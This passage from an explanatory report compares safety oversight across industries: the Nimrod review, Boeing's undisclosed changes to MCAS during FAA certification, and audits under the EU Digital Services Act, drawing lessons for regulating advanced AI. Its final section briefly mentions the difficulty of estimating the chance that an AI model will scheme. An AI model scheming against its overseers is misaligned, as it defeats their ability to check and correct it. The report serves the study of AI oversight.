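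The ministry also flew the aircraft, paid for the safety case and decided whether to accept it, and no outside regulator could reject it. After the review, the government set up a separate Military Aviation Authority. Haddon-Cave also wanted shorter safety cases, written mainly by the people who run the equipment, because a long document from a contractor is easy to file without reading.

### What Boeing did not tell the regulator

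A regulator with the power to refuse can still approve something it does not understand. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify each new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. It certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

In both crashes, a faulty sensor indicated that the plane's nose was too high, so a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. MCAS relied on that sensor alone, and the pilots' manual did not explain the program.

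US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to do certification work on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 people in this role, and the FAA office that supervised them had a few dozen. The FAA handed over most of the certification plans for the 737 MAX as the project went on. Investigations by a US House of Representatives committee and others showed how it lost track of MCAS:

1. Boeing first designed MCAS to work only at high speed and to move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees. The FAA knew about this version.
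2. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. It did not send the FAA a revised safety assessment that fully covered the change.
3. Boeing asked the FAA's training specialists to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. They agreed without knowing how powerful it had become.
4. In a Boeing simulator test in 2012, a pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, which the pilot judged could be catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about the result, but the committee found no evidence that they told the FAA.

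An international panel of aviation regulators reported in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, and had been too little involved, to judge Boeing's certification work independently. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training specialists. Prosecutors charged one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

Delegation began because regulators were short of staff, but it also widened the gap between what they knew and what manufacturers knew. The engineers who understood MCAS best worked for Boeing, and the FAA depended on them to recognise what the agency needed to know. A delegate who reported a serious problem could delay their employer's most important product.

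The FAA also hesitated even when it had more information. After the first 737 MAX crash, it estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the aircraft. It still let the plane fly while Boeing worked on the software, and grounded it only after the second crash, when many other countries had already done so.

In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. It kept the system of delegation but gave the FAA more control over who could act on the agency's behalf.

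### Yearly audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act combines a supervisory fee with outside audits, but does not require permission in advance. It applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess the "systemic risks" they pose, such as harm to children or the spread of illegal content, and hire an independent auditor every year. The Commission added ChatGPT to the services covered by these rules in August 2026, as a search engine, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026).

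The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. It can also seek a ban, but Peers describes the threshold as very high, because the company must in effect refuse to remove illegal content and a court must be involved. A nuclear operator must convince the regulator before starting operations, whereas the Commission must build a case against a platform that is already running.

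The companies pay for this supervision. Kroet (2025) reports that the Commission charged them €58.2 million in 2024 for its work in 2025. Meta and TikTok challenged their first fees, and the EU's General Court annulled the decisions because the Commission had put its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. The court left the fees in force for the time being and found no error in the duty to pay (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Digital Services Act*, 2025).

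The law also caps each fee at 0.05% of the company's worldwide net income. A platform that makes no profit therefore pays nothing, however much work it creates for the regulator. An AI regulator that copied this rule would collect nothing from a developer running at a loss.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it has an interest in how the audit system is perceived.

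| | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual duties rated positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |

Most services passed most of the individual tests but failed overall, because a few failures can be enough for a negative overall opinion. A reader who wants to know how well a platform did has to look at the individual ratings.

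Those are also hard to compare. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative rating in the first round, but it had the highest share of negative ratings in the second, under the same auditor. Its conduct may have worsened, but such a large swing in one year suggests that the auditor's approach changed too.

Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) have been weakest on systemic risk, the part of the law closest to a safety case. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, read all 19 reports from the first round and found that auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process and had matched each risk to a safeguard. They seldom checked whether it had judged the risks correctly. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits.

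The auditors' industry group advised them to avoid conclusions on many of the duties that the Commission was already investigating, because the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. For this reason, auditors gave four platforms no opinion on systemic risk. Albert thinks auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later disagreed with them. As a result, the audits can lack conclusions on the duties that a regulator has the most reason to worry about.

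In the first round, FTI Consulting gave X, formerly Twitter, negative ratings on systemic risk even though the Commission was investigating. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation, and hired another firm, BDO, for the second round. BDO followed the industry group's advice and withheld its opinion on the duties under investigation. Whereas Facebook had rewritten the standard after PwC criticised it, X replaced the auditor that had criticised it, which nothing in the law prevented.

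The methods also lack technical depth. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, studied the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found that auditors tested the same legal duties in very different ways. They want auditors to create simulated users and record what the platform shows them. They cite an earlier study that used a similar method and found that TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the explanation for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who only read TikTok's description of its explanations would have had no reason to suspect this.

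Even a firm audit finding may not change much. In the latest round, the auditor FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting children for the second year in a row, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Pornhub again refused to check the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites. FTI rejected the argument but can't compel the company to change. That is up to the European Commission, which by KPMG's count in January 2026 had sent 58 requests for information under the Digital Services Act, opened 15 investigations and concluded three.

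### Which features went with closer checking

| | Must a regulator agree first? | Who pays for the checking? | Who examined the details? | What went wrong anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear power | Yes | Site operators | ONR's specialists, by sampling | Warning signs increased at Hartlepool |
| UK offshore oil | Yes | Operators | HSE's specialists, and verifiers the operator appoints | Equipment deteriorated after acceptance |
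| Nimrod | No outside regulator | Ministry of Defence | BAE and the ministry's project team | They missed the fire risk |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Yes | Mostly taxpayers and air passengers; Boeing paid its own delegates | Largely Boeing employees | The FAA did not understand MCAS |
| Digital Services Act | No | Platforms | Auditors the platform chooses | Auditors withheld opinions, and X replaced its critic |

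The power to refuse changes the simple inspection model less than one might expect. The model assumed that a company keeps its gain G even if the regulator catches it. If the regulator can withhold permission, a company that it catches loses G as well as paying the penalty F, so honest reporting pays when

p × d × (F + G) > G.

For the ten invented firms, the chance of detection that the regulator needs falls only from 10% to about 9%.

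The larger effect of a hold point is that delay costs the operator money, because work cannot continue until the regulator's questions are answered. When a privacy authority takes a year to examine a product, the company can sell it in the meantime and has little reason to answer quickly. At a hold point, the operator also has to show that the plant is safe, so the regulator does not have to prove that it is dangerous. This arrangement also works for honest mistakes, which fines do little to deter.

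But the FAA had this power and still approved the 737 MAX. A regulator can only refuse for reasons it knows about.

Fees give the regulator enough staff time, and ONR's system has the advantage that its income rises with its workload. But the Digital Services Act shows that a well-funded regulator can still receive shallow audits if the companies choose the auditors. Nuclear operators, by contrast, cannot choose a more lenient regulator than ONR.

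A regulator with few companies to supervise can check each one closely, but it won't necessarily do so. The FAA oversees only a few makers of large airliners, and the strictest part of the Digital Services Act covers about 25 services.

In-house expertise seems to matter most. ONR employs people who can question an operator's analysis of graphite. The FAA relied heavily on Boeing's staff to assess MCAS, and the Nimrod's independent adviser did not read the safety analysis. Five cases can't prove this, especially since the Nimrod and the 737 MAX are famous because they failed. Less well-known products may have passed equally weak checks without having an accident.

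Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Public vs Private Bodies*, a wider study of nine audit systems for high-risk industries. Governments tended to do more of the checking themselves where mistakes could seriously harm outsiders, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and claims were expensive to verify. For advanced AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those that need deep access, and leave much of the work on company governance and security to supervised private auditors. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff.

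Stein and colleagues did not measure which systems worked best, so the fact that a practice is common does not show that it works well. They cite aviation as an example of heavy government involvement at every stage. But as the 737 MAX showed, a regulator can be formally in charge of a stage while the manufacturer's employees do much of the work.

The privacy authorities' shortage of staff therefore has a lot to do with how legislators designed privacy regulation. They gave the authorities an enormous number of organisations to supervise, usually funded the work from public budgets, and let companies start handling personal data without prior approval. The information gap is more general, since it also appeared in aviation, where the regulator had far more power over each product than any privacy authority has.

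### What these industries already know

Nuclear and offshore regulators also have decades of records of leaks, fires and worn parts, and engineering standards that operators and inspectors both accept. No legislator can create these quickly. A reviewer can ask how often a type of valve fails and check the operator's answer against the records. DeepMind's reviewers criticised its safety case for lacking numerical risk targets, but nobody has comparable records for calculating the chance that a model will scheme.

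The pace also differs. Hartlepool has generated electricity since 1983, and its inspectors have had time to learn how that design ages, whereas DeepMind's safety case was meant to last four months.

Experience can also mislead, because severe accidents are so rare that a long period without one is weak evidence that the checking works. Thirty years of flying wrongly persuaded people that the Nimrod was safe, and Boeing added MCAS to a family of aircraft that had been in service for half a century. British regulators can at least test many of the parts on which a safety case depends, such as valves, pumps and graphite, without waiting for a disaster. Few parts of an AI system fail in ways that regulators understand that well.
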